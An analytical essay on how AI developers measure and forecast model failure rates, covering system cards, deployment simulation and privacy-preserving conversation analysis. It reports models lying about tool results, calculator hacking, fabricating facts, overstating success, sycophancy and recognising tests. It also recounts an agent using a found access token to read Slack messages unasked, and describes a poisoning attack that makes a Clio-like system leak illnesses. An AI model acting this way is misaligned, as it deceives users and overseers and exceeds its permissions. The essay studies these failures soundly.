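OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also compares the August and October versions of GPT-5 on challenging prompts. The share of safe replies rose from 65.3% to 70.6% for threatening harassment and from 78.5% to 91.0% for exploitative sexual content, but fell from 93.3% to 92.5% for extremism.

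Later cards contain two more measures of how ChatGPT handles mental health. On challenging prompts, OpenAI found that 8.5% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies were unsafe, down from 31.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, will give a disallowed mental-health reply in about 0.02% of all conversation turns, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5.

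The 0.02% rate is reassuring about ChatGPT as a whole, but it is a poor guide to how often the people most at risk get bad replies, because the total includes every recipe and homework question. If one turn in 100 came from someone in distress, and all the bad replies went to those people, 2% of the replies they received would be bad. If only one turn in 1,000 did, 20% would be bad. A psychiatrist deciding whether to warn patients about ChatGPT would need the rate among conversations with people in distress. OpenAI already has classifiers that find such conversations, so it could estimate this rate and publish it next to the overall one.

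### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

In March 2026, OpenAI began including forecasts from deployment simulation in its system cards. The first forecast, in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), was that 99.9534% of outputs would not violate the harassment policy, leaving about 47 violations in every 100,000 outputs.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put the rate of harassing replies at about 56 in 100,000 turns. In July, OpenAI forecast a rate of 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a hypothetical billion turns a day, the number of harassing replies would fall from 560,000 to 86,000 a day.

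The 56 and the 8.6 probably differ mainly because OpenAI measured them differently. For the July card, OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 through its new simulation, which predicted that the two models would produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average. The difference was statistically significant in only two categories, and harassment was not one of them. OpenAI had changed its method so much since April that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened in production.

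The two categories that changed were sexual content, which rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and the mental-health replies. Even these changes need some caution, because OpenAI did not adjust for testing many categories at once. It counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, so in a test of 20 categories, up to two could pass by luck.

OpenAI forecast deception rates for the same models. It expected GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and to conceal uncertainty 10% less often. It found no calculator hacking in the simulated conversations. The earlier results for GPT-5.5 were mixed, and invented facts appeared to increase. OpenAI suspected that some of these were false alarms that arose because it had removed personal details from the conversations.

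All these forecasts describe the model without ChatGPT's filters, which block some bad replies, so OpenAI expects users to encounter lower rates. A buyer who wants to use the model without OpenAI's filters would care more about the forecast, while a parent whose child uses ChatGPT would care more about the rate after filtering.

GPT-5.5's failure rates on challenging prompts were also far higher than those estimated for ordinary use. It failed on 17.8% of challenging harassment prompts, about 320 times its forecast rate of 0.056%. For sexual content, it failed on 7.5% of challenging prompts, about 150 times the 0.05% that OpenAI later estimated in simulated production. Because the ratio differs between categories, no single factor converts failure rates on challenging prompts into rates for ordinary use.

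OpenAI does use such a factor in its test for gender bias, which compares a model's replies to users with typically male and typically female names. It chose more than 600 prompts to be ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI said it expected its models to be about ten times less biased in typical use than on the test. In the GPT-5.4 card, it said only that they would be less biased, though it still divided by ten. OpenAI could now use deployment simulation to measure the rate on representative prompts instead.

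Some responses counted as failures on challenging prompts don't break the developer's policies. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from users asking for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow. It left the score in the table and added a note.

### How OpenAI changed its factuality reporting

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI still measured factual errors on representative prompts, and it also reported results for five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing enabled, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each subject. A separate rate for finance and tax is more useful to a tax adviser than one average for all of ChatGPT. Even at a 1% error rate, though, an answer with 20 claims has about an 18%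 chance of containing at least one error if the errors are independent.

By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting a different measure. For the hallucination section of the GPT-5.5 card, it had the new model respond to past conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and compared the results with GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims. OpenAI said it wanted to focus on errors that harm the user's experience, and that these conversations are not a representative sample of traffic.

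For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also measured whether the model repeats the specific error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. The GPT-6 Astra card uses the same two measures and reports a larger improvement. In that card, OpenAI says it expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than the true rates, and warns readers not to treat them as hallucination rates in production.

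There are good reasons for the newer test. When few claims are wrong, a representative sample contains mostly correct answers, and grading those teaches a developer little about reducing errors. Flagged conversations contain more of the mistakes that bothered someone enough to report them.

But the test on flagged conversations cannot replace the old one. The GPT-5 chart showed that about one in nine replies from gpt-5-main had a major error. Readers can't estimate such a rate from the flagged conversations because they don't know how rare those conversations are. The flagged conversations also leave out every error that users failed to notice.

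Selecting conversations this way can also favour the newer model, which a representative sample would not do. Suppose two models each get 10% of factual questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test made up of questions the older model got wrong, the older model would fail almost every question and the newer one about 10%, even though they are equally accurate. The effect is weaker if the flagged conversations come from several earlier models, or if the older model does better on a second try. It is strongest for the measure of repeated errors, because the newer model never made the original errors.

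OpenAI could publish both results, as it does for disallowed content, where the GPT-5.5 card has one section on challenging prompts and another on representative ones. It has already built the grader and sampled the prompts for the old measure, so publishing both would take little extra work.

### What the GPT-6 Astra card adds

The Astra card's sections on model safety, hallucinations and alignment contain one forecast, for coding by OpenAI's staff. They contain none for representative ChatGPT conversations, although OpenAI made such forecasts for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. For the coding forecast, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past Codex tasks and had a monitor grade the severity of the final step from 0 to 4. At level 3, the model does something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

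Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). In one of Astra's cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It searched a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used the token to read Slack messages without asking.

Milder problems were common. The monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at level 1 or 2, compared with 19.46% of Sol's. Most of these flags were for overstated confidence or exaggerated success, which matter less than a deleted database. Flags fell overall, but searches for credentials went up.

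The results are useful for comparing two models on the same work. They are much weaker as estimates of what customers will encounter, because OpenAI's engineers have different tasks, permissions and habits from, say, a small business using Codex to maintain a website. OpenAI presents the results as a signal about risk inside the company. Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so some of its good behaviour might not carry over to real work. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, which suggests that suspicion doesn't account for most of the improvement.

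OpenAI has some evidence that this kind of simulation predicts real behaviour. The simulation predicted more severe misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored staff use of Sol. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low.

Readers may also struggle to tell how OpenAI produced some of its figures. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said the Astra card does not always properly explain its evaluations. OpenAI said in a disclaimer in its announcement that evaluation scores were the maximum at any level of effort, meaning the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. These scores are a poor guide to ordinary use because many people will use a faster or cheaper setting.

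OpenAI could fill the gap with observed rates. It writes in both the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards that it continues to monitor the categories of disallowed content after launch, so it could add the results to a card a month or two after release. It already revises its cards, and in September 2026 it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding a mistake in how it ran the test.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

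Anthropic's best-known figures on real use concern a harm that is harder to define than a false claim. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could weaken a person's control over their own beliefs and decisions. They used an AI classifier to grade how serious the potential for harm was in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025.

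"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" describes three kinds of harm. In reality distortion, a user ends up with false beliefs, for example because Claude has agreed that the user's colleagues are conspiring against them. In value distortion, the user adopts a moral judgement from Claude that is not really their own. In action distortion, the user does something that does not fit their values, such as sending a partner a break-up message that Claude wrote in full.

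Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value distortion in about 1 in 2,100 and for action distortion in about 1 in 6,000. At the first rate, a sample of 1.5 million conversations would include about 1,150 such cases. Mild cases were far more common, and rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

These rates come from a very large sample, so random sampling error is small. Deciding what to count is the harder problem. The classifier judged the potential for harm from the text of a conversation, and the researchers did not follow up with users to find out whether they had acted on a false belief. Some users may have been writing fiction or testing Claude. Others may have been harmed by a series of conversations that each looked harmless. The rates also cover only one company's consumer product, so they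 don't apply to ChatGPT or to businesses' use of Claude through the API.

The study also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The evidence for this trend is weaker than for the main rates because it comes from conversations that users chose to rate. These users are unlikely to be typical, and the mix of people who give ratings may have changed over the year. Users may also have begun to discuss more personal subjects with Claude, or newer models may have behaved differently. The researchers could not tell which of these explained the increase.

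Users tended to rate the conversations with potential for harm more favourably than others. If someone wants to hear that their suspicions are correct, a reply that confirms them will seem helpful. This is a serious problem for any measure that relies on users to report failures, including OpenAI's test on flagged factual errors, because many of these conversations would go unreported.

### Technical faults in Claude

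In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gave a different kind of figure, the share of requests affected by a bug. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic found three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31, after Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic.

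About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is much higher than the typical percentage of requests that were misrouted, because one person sends many requests and is counted if any of them is misrouted.

None of these figures is an error rate, because an answer could be good or bad whether or not the request was misrouted. But the episode supports the case for measuring failures on live traffic. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured the decline users reported, and that its privacy controls had limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to find the cause. Regularly measuring error rates on a small random sample might have revealed the problem sooner, if the bugs caused enough bad answers to stand out from normal variation.

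### What the transparency index can and cannot show

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave IBM the highest score, 95 out of 100. Anthropic received 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, and xAI 14. The index does not cover error rates on real traffic, so these scores do not show which companies publish them. OpenAI scored below average despite the figures in its system cards. Adding a question about observed error rates, with credit for stating the unit and the sampling method, would make the index more useful to anyone who wants to know how often a product fails.

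The main figures, by date of publication, are:

| Developer | Figure | Kind | Unit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Major factual error: gpt-5-thinking 4.8%, o3 22.0% | Test on representative prompts | Replies | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Flagged deception: gpt-5-thinking 2.1%, o3 4.8% | Test on representative conversations | Replies | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | Sycophancy in gpt-5-main: down 69% (free users) and 75% (paying users) | Observed in early live trial | Replies | August 2025 |
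| Anthropic | Misrouted Sonnet 4 traffic: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Observed technical fault | Requests | September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania: 0.07% | Observed, but counts people in distress | Weekly users | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Unsafe replies on threatening harassment, October GPT-5: 29.4% | Challenging prompts | Replies | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | Deception: GPT-5.2 Thinking 1.6%, GPT-5.1 Thinking 7.7% | Observed in live trial before release | Replies | December 2025 |
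| Anthropic | Severe potential for reality distortion: about 1 in 1,300 | Observed | Conversations | January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Harassment, GPT-5.4 Thinking: 47 per 100,000 | Forecast | Replies | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | Harassment, GPT-5.5: 56 per 100,000 | Forecast | Turns | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Harassment, GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.6 per 100,000 | Forecast | Turns | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Severe misbehaviour flags: GPT-6 Astra 0.063%, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.135% | Simulation of staff coding | Tasks | September 2026 |

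## Forecasting a rate before release and checking it afterwards

A developer can use a forecast made by deployment simulation to decide whether to release a model, whereas an observed rate is available only after release. But readers need to know how wrong these forecasts tend to be before they rely on one.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe the method in five steps.

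1. Sample the openings of past conversations. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and drop everything after it.
2. Generate new replies. The unreleased model answers the last message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search for new failures. An automated audit looks through the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
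4. Freeze the graders and make the forecast. The researchers add any new kinds of failure to their list, settle the grading instructions for each kind and count. If a grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
5. Measure again after release. The same graders label real replies from the released model, and the researchers report how far off the forecasts were.

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT to draft a letter to her landlord, asks for a more polite version, and then asks whether the landlord can keep her deposit. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's two drafts, and answers the question about the deposit. The simulation ends there, so it can't show how the tenant would have reacted or what the model would have told her next.

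In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. That is reassuring about common failures but, because all the earlier replies in a simulated conversation come from the old model, less so about slow failures, in which a chatbot goes along with someone's delusion a little further in each reply.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The study, which OpenAI published in June 2026, drew roughly 700,000 of its 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, since the researchers made them after people had used those models. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are a better test because the researchers committed to them before looking at the results.

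The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for recording predictions in advance. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 it registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so the team couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to fit them. But its main analysis used the forecasts made after release. The revision didn't improve the forecasts in every category. For harassing replies, the March forecast in GPT-5.4's system card was about 47 per 100,000, the revised forecast was 36.5, and the observed rate was 63.4.

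The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
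| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, in which ChatGPT misstates what a tool returned or makes up a result, became three times as common. The simulation predicted this almost exactly, while a developer who assumed no change would have missed it. The simulation did worse on fabricated facts, which are statements the model presents as true although its own chain of thought indicates otherwise. It forecast a rate less than half of GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate rose.

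The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. At a hypothetical billion replies a day, OpenAI would have expected 17,000 cases and seen 352,000. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how reliable the method is in its current form. Yet their audit would have caught the behaviour before GPT-5.1 was released, so simulation can reveal that a failure exists and still estimate its frequency very poorly.

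Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low. Twelve of the 18 retrospective forecasts of disallowed content were also too low. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous than overestimating it for someone deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI has since changed its software, so later forecasts may not have the same tendency, but a cautious reader would treat them as more likely to be too low than too high.

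### Predicting the direction of change

The researchers predict whether a failure will become more or less common by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model, so any bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. For example, the simulations correctly predicted that harassment would rise between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but they greatly underestimated the increase. The simulated rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6 per 100,000, while the real rate rose from 32.0 to 70.4.

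For nine categories of disallowed content, the researchers could compare simulation with the challenging prompts that OpenAI already used in its system cards. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in 7. In the remaining case, sexual content in GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted a decrease, but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000.

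Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, and the researchers counted that as wrong. This is fair, because a test that every model passes can't show that a problem is growing. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. That whole difference comes from violent wrongdoing in two releases, so it is weak evidence that the simulation is better in general.

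When rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts were right in 9, so neither did much better than a coin toss.

### The assumption that nothing changes

The researchers also tested the simulation against a very simple forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2 had. They scored each forecast with the formula

score = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)],

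where p is the forecast rate and q is the observed rate. Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when the forecast is exactly right. A twofold error costs more for a common failure than for a rare one, so fabricated facts count for far more than extremism.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66). The study therefore found no evidence that simulation predicts better than assuming no change.

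A copying error had earlier made the simulation look better. In the registered analysis, the researchers entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Since the observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 322.3, the mistake made the assumption of no change seem far less accurate than it was. With the wrong number, the p-value was 0.20. The researchers found the error after seeing the results and, to their credit, corrected it even though the correction made their method look worse.

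They also corrected a mistake in how they had converted results on challenging prompts into forecast rates. After the correction, the simulation did better than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They caution that this result is not confirmatory, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which categories will change. The comparison also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of those 11 categories.

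Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 forecasts for the three releases. A high correlation is easier to get here because some failures are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with observed rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's earlier rates.

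OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, half of the forecasts would have been between about 7 and 15. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that affects one reply in 1,000 from one that affects one in 100,000, but often too rough to show whether a new model is slightly better than the last.

### Where the errors come from

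A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate these causes, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 was in use and then replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that replay the traffic is right, so any remaining difference from the observed rate comes from the environment or from chance. The total error is then

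forecast ÷ observed = (forecast ÷ replay) × (replay ÷ observed).

The first factor measures the effect of changed traffic, and the second measures the effect of the environment. These effects can cancel out. If the forecast is 20 per 100,000, the replay gives 10 and the observed rate is 20, the forecast looks perfect even though each effect changed the rate by a factor of two, in opposite directions.

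The largest errors came mostly from the simulated environment. If the simulation had been perfect, the biggest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can make a simulation more realistic, but they can't sample conversations that haven't happened yet.

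Changes in traffic may be harder to deal with. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers drew conversations from a long period, and they now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

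The four models in the study were also similar products, released within about seven months. If a new version of ChatGPT could manage people's bank accounts, old conversations would contain few requests to move money, so a simulation based on them would provide little information about how often the model sends money to the wrong place. Seasons and world events can also change what people ask.

### Whether models recognise the simulation

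A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, which would make its measured failure rate too low. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and label each one as real use or a test. It labelled 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of simulated traffic as tests, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of the runs in each group of conventional tests.

The detector relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

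The researchers also searched the model's chain of thought for reasoning about how someone might be grading or monitoring it, which they call metagaming. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. The rate was 62% on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and 76% on tests for reward hacking, in which it exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

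This is the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests, and it comes from using real people's messages, which few test writers could imitate at scale. The match in rates is limited evidence, though, because the detector evaluated conversations one at a time, and a model could notice something odd about a simulated conversation without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Simulating coding agents

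Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which reads or changes something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database or a website. It can be impossible to recreate all of these as they were at a particular time. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete the data that the test is meant to protect.

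OpenAI solves this by having another model, the simulator, make up the tool's response. If the agent asks for a list of files, the simulator writes a plausible list. To make these responses realistic, OpenAI gives the simulator the record of what originally happened, a copy of the code as it was then, where it can run commands, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some network services. An agent that repeats one of the original calls can get the original result, even if that was a failed connection. Reproducing such failures matters because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.

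Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, almost the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

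OpenAI had reported a similar figure, 47.5%, in the GPT-5.5 card in April. In its tests for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, the figure was 42.6%, so the judge spotted the simulated sessions somewhat more often. The judge was a newer model by then and may have been better at the task. Astra also suspected a test far more often in the replay than agents had in the original sessions. Part of that difference is due to Astra itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on the same tasks was 2.8%, against Astra's 9.6%. OpenAI considers the judge's 42.6% the more informative measure because the original sessions came from a mix of models.

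### The forecasts that OpenAI did not check

OpenAI published its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and warned that the method was still experimental and that some estimates had significant biases. The GPT-5.6 card, published three months later, did not report how those forecasts had turned out. OpenAI said it had not checked them because its methods had changed, and promised to prioritize making such checks possible in future cards.

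This explanation is incomplete, because a better way of generating replies doesn't change a forecast that is already public. OpenAI could have checked the April forecasts by running April's graders on real GPT-5.5 conversations sampled by April's rules, unless it had also changed the graders or the rules and could no longer use the old ones. OpenAI doesn't specify which parts it changed.

In place of the missing check, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in rare categories, where chance could explain them. This is good evidence that the simulated environment had become realistic. But the replay used a model already in use and that model's own traffic, so it didn't test a forecast made before release. Comparing its 1.2 with the June study's median of 1.5 would overstate the demonstrated improvement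 in the forecasts.

The Astra card's section on disallowed content does not check the GPT-5.6 forecasts. OpenAI published two more safety documents in October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and neither has a section on forecasts in its chapter on model safety. By the time of the Astra card, OpenAI had published ChatGPT forecasts for three models and checked them for one. It had also checked its coding forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol against staff use, with good results.

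OpenAI could prevent the problem by keeping each set of graders until it has checked the forecasts made with them. When it improves a grader, it could run both the old and new versions for one release. Grading another sample of conversations costs far less than training a model.

### What a checked forecast adds to an observed rate

When a developer publishes only an observed rate, readers have to trust that it didn't choose the definition of failure, or the weeks it counted, after seeing the results. A forecast that fixes the graders and the period in advance leaves the developer much less room to do this. If the developer later changes the definition of harassment, readers will at least notice that nobody checked the old forecast, as happened with GPT-5.5.

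A record of checked forecasts also helps readers judge the next one. If a developer's forecasts for rare failures have often been three times too low, a hospital considering a new model can adjust its forecast upward. A single checked release gives only a rough idea of how far off the developer's forecasts tend to be.

Agreement between a forecast and an observed rate doesn't show that either is correct, because the same graders are used for both. If 40 of every 100,000 replies contain a certain failure and the graders catch only half of them, the forecast and the observed rate could both be 20 per 100,000, which is half the true rate.

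For most buyers, the observed rate is the more useful of the two. It describes the product people are using, and GPT-5.2's observed rates predicted GPT-5.4's failures about as well as the simulation did. If OpenAI had published those rates at the time, outsiders could have made reasonable forecasts without seeing any conversations. They would have missed the jump in lying about tools, though. Warning of such jumps before release is the best reason for a developer to run the simulation as well.

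Neither figure covers failures too rare to appear in the sample, or the conversations that OpenAI excludes from it.

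## Privacy and the reading of users' conversations

Measuring and publishing an error rate could harm users' privacy in two ways. A person or program has to read private conversations to calculate the rate, and the published number might reveal something about someone in the sample. The second risk is tiny for a rate covering many users. The reading is the harder problem, and much of it happens whether or not the company publishes anything.

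### What a published total reveals

Suppose OpenAI published a figure of 105 failures in 300,000 replies. Someone could use it to work out whether a particular person's reply was one of the failures only if they already knew the results of the other 299,999. That is unlikely, but a technique called differential privacy protects even against someone who knows that much.

Differential privacy means adding random noise to a result, so that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one person's data had been left out. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a Google system for summarising chatbot conversations, give the standard definition. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible result

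probability with the person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it,

and the same with the two sides swapped. The number ε is the privacy parameter. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

For a count, the noise typically has a standard deviation of

√2 × (the most that one person can change the count) ÷ ε.

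If the developer samples at most one turn from each user, one person can change the count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the standard deviation of the added noise is then about 1.4.

Williams and colleagues observed calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, which would be about 105 cases in 300,000 replies. After adding noise, OpenAI would usually publish a count between 102 and 108, or a rate between 34 and 36 per 100,000. The noise would increase the total uncertainty by only about 1%, because sampling error is much larger, with a standard deviation of about 10 cases.

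The same noise would make small counts in a table useless. Suppose a developer breaks its figures down by language and finds three bad replies about self-harm in Faroese, which fewer than 100,000 people speak. If it published the exact count, someone who knew that a Faroese colleague had been in crisis might guess that the colleague was one of the three. Noise would usually move the published count to anywhere between 0 and 6, so readers couldn't tell whether there was a problem at all. The developer could combine Faroese with other languages or take a larger sample, but it can't publish an accurate count of three people and also hide each of them.

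Publishing more figures also requires more noise. If one reply could count as a failure in all 20 of OpenAI's categories, keeping the total ε at 1 would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 28 cases in each category. Counting each reply in at most two categories would reduce it to 2.8. Liu and colleagues use a similar cap, taking no more than five keywords from each conversation. Privacy loss also adds up across reports, so four quarterly reports with ε = 1 each could amount to ε = 4 for someone sampled every time.

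Google has already applied differential privacy to real traffic. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations without reading a prompt or looking at an image. A model answered yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user had asked to remove an object from a picture. Measuring an error rate requires the same kind of answers. The total ε was at most 0.04, so one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. The guarantee applied to each conversation rather than each person, so the conversations of someone who had 50 could together make a result up to about 7 times as likely. The noise added for privacy prevented precise comparisons of prompt wording.

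Leaving out small cells protects privacy less well if no noise is added. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the missing conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it leads to information about an identifiable person or organisation.

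### Removing names

Before Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations, software removed account identifiers and identifying details. This process, called de-identification, stops a researcher from casually seeing who wrote what. It works less well when the story identifies the person. For example, "I'm the only vet on the island and I've started taking the ketamine" contains no name, address or account number, but a reader who knows which island it is could identify the writer.

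Software also fails to remove some personal details. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had models summarise 100 invented medical conversations, with instructions to leave out personally identifiable information. The summaries by Claude Haiku 3, a small Anthropic model, still mentioned the patient's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%. Calling all of this leakage is a little harsh, since the instructions listed details such as names and phone numbers, and the disease was often the point of the conversation. But a relative or colleague could recognise someone from a combination of age, gender and illness.

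### Grading without human readers

A model can grade conversations without any person seeing them. Since a model has already processed each conversation to reply, a second model adds little risk by processing it again. The risk depends more on what the second model records and who can see it. A grader that outputs only "pass" or "fail" reveals much less than one that writes a summary.

Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights, does write summaries. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection.

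1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. A final model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and counts. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final descriptions, but Tamkin and colleagues give no mathematical guarantee of privacy because differential privacy is difficult to apply to free text. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

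Anthropic tells users that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations, but staff had to read some to check whether Clio worked. They compared 200 conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Users have less privacy when Anthropic runs Clio to look for misuse, because it then drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

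### An attack on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could make a system like Clio reveal someone's illness by adding conversations to its data. They attacked a local copy, using public conversations mixed with invented medical ones, and assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the system ran on Qwen models, the attacker confidently named a disease for 65% of targets and was almost always right. With Claude models, the attacker did so for 17% of targets and was right every time.

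The attack worked less often on larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded for 2% of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. The researchers also ensured that the target's conversation was in the data, whereas a real attacker couldn't be sure that Anthropic had sampled it. The average user's risk is therefore small. But Clio's automated privacy check failed to flag any of the 163 successful leaks in one test, and gave more than half of them its best privacy score, so it is a poor final safeguard.

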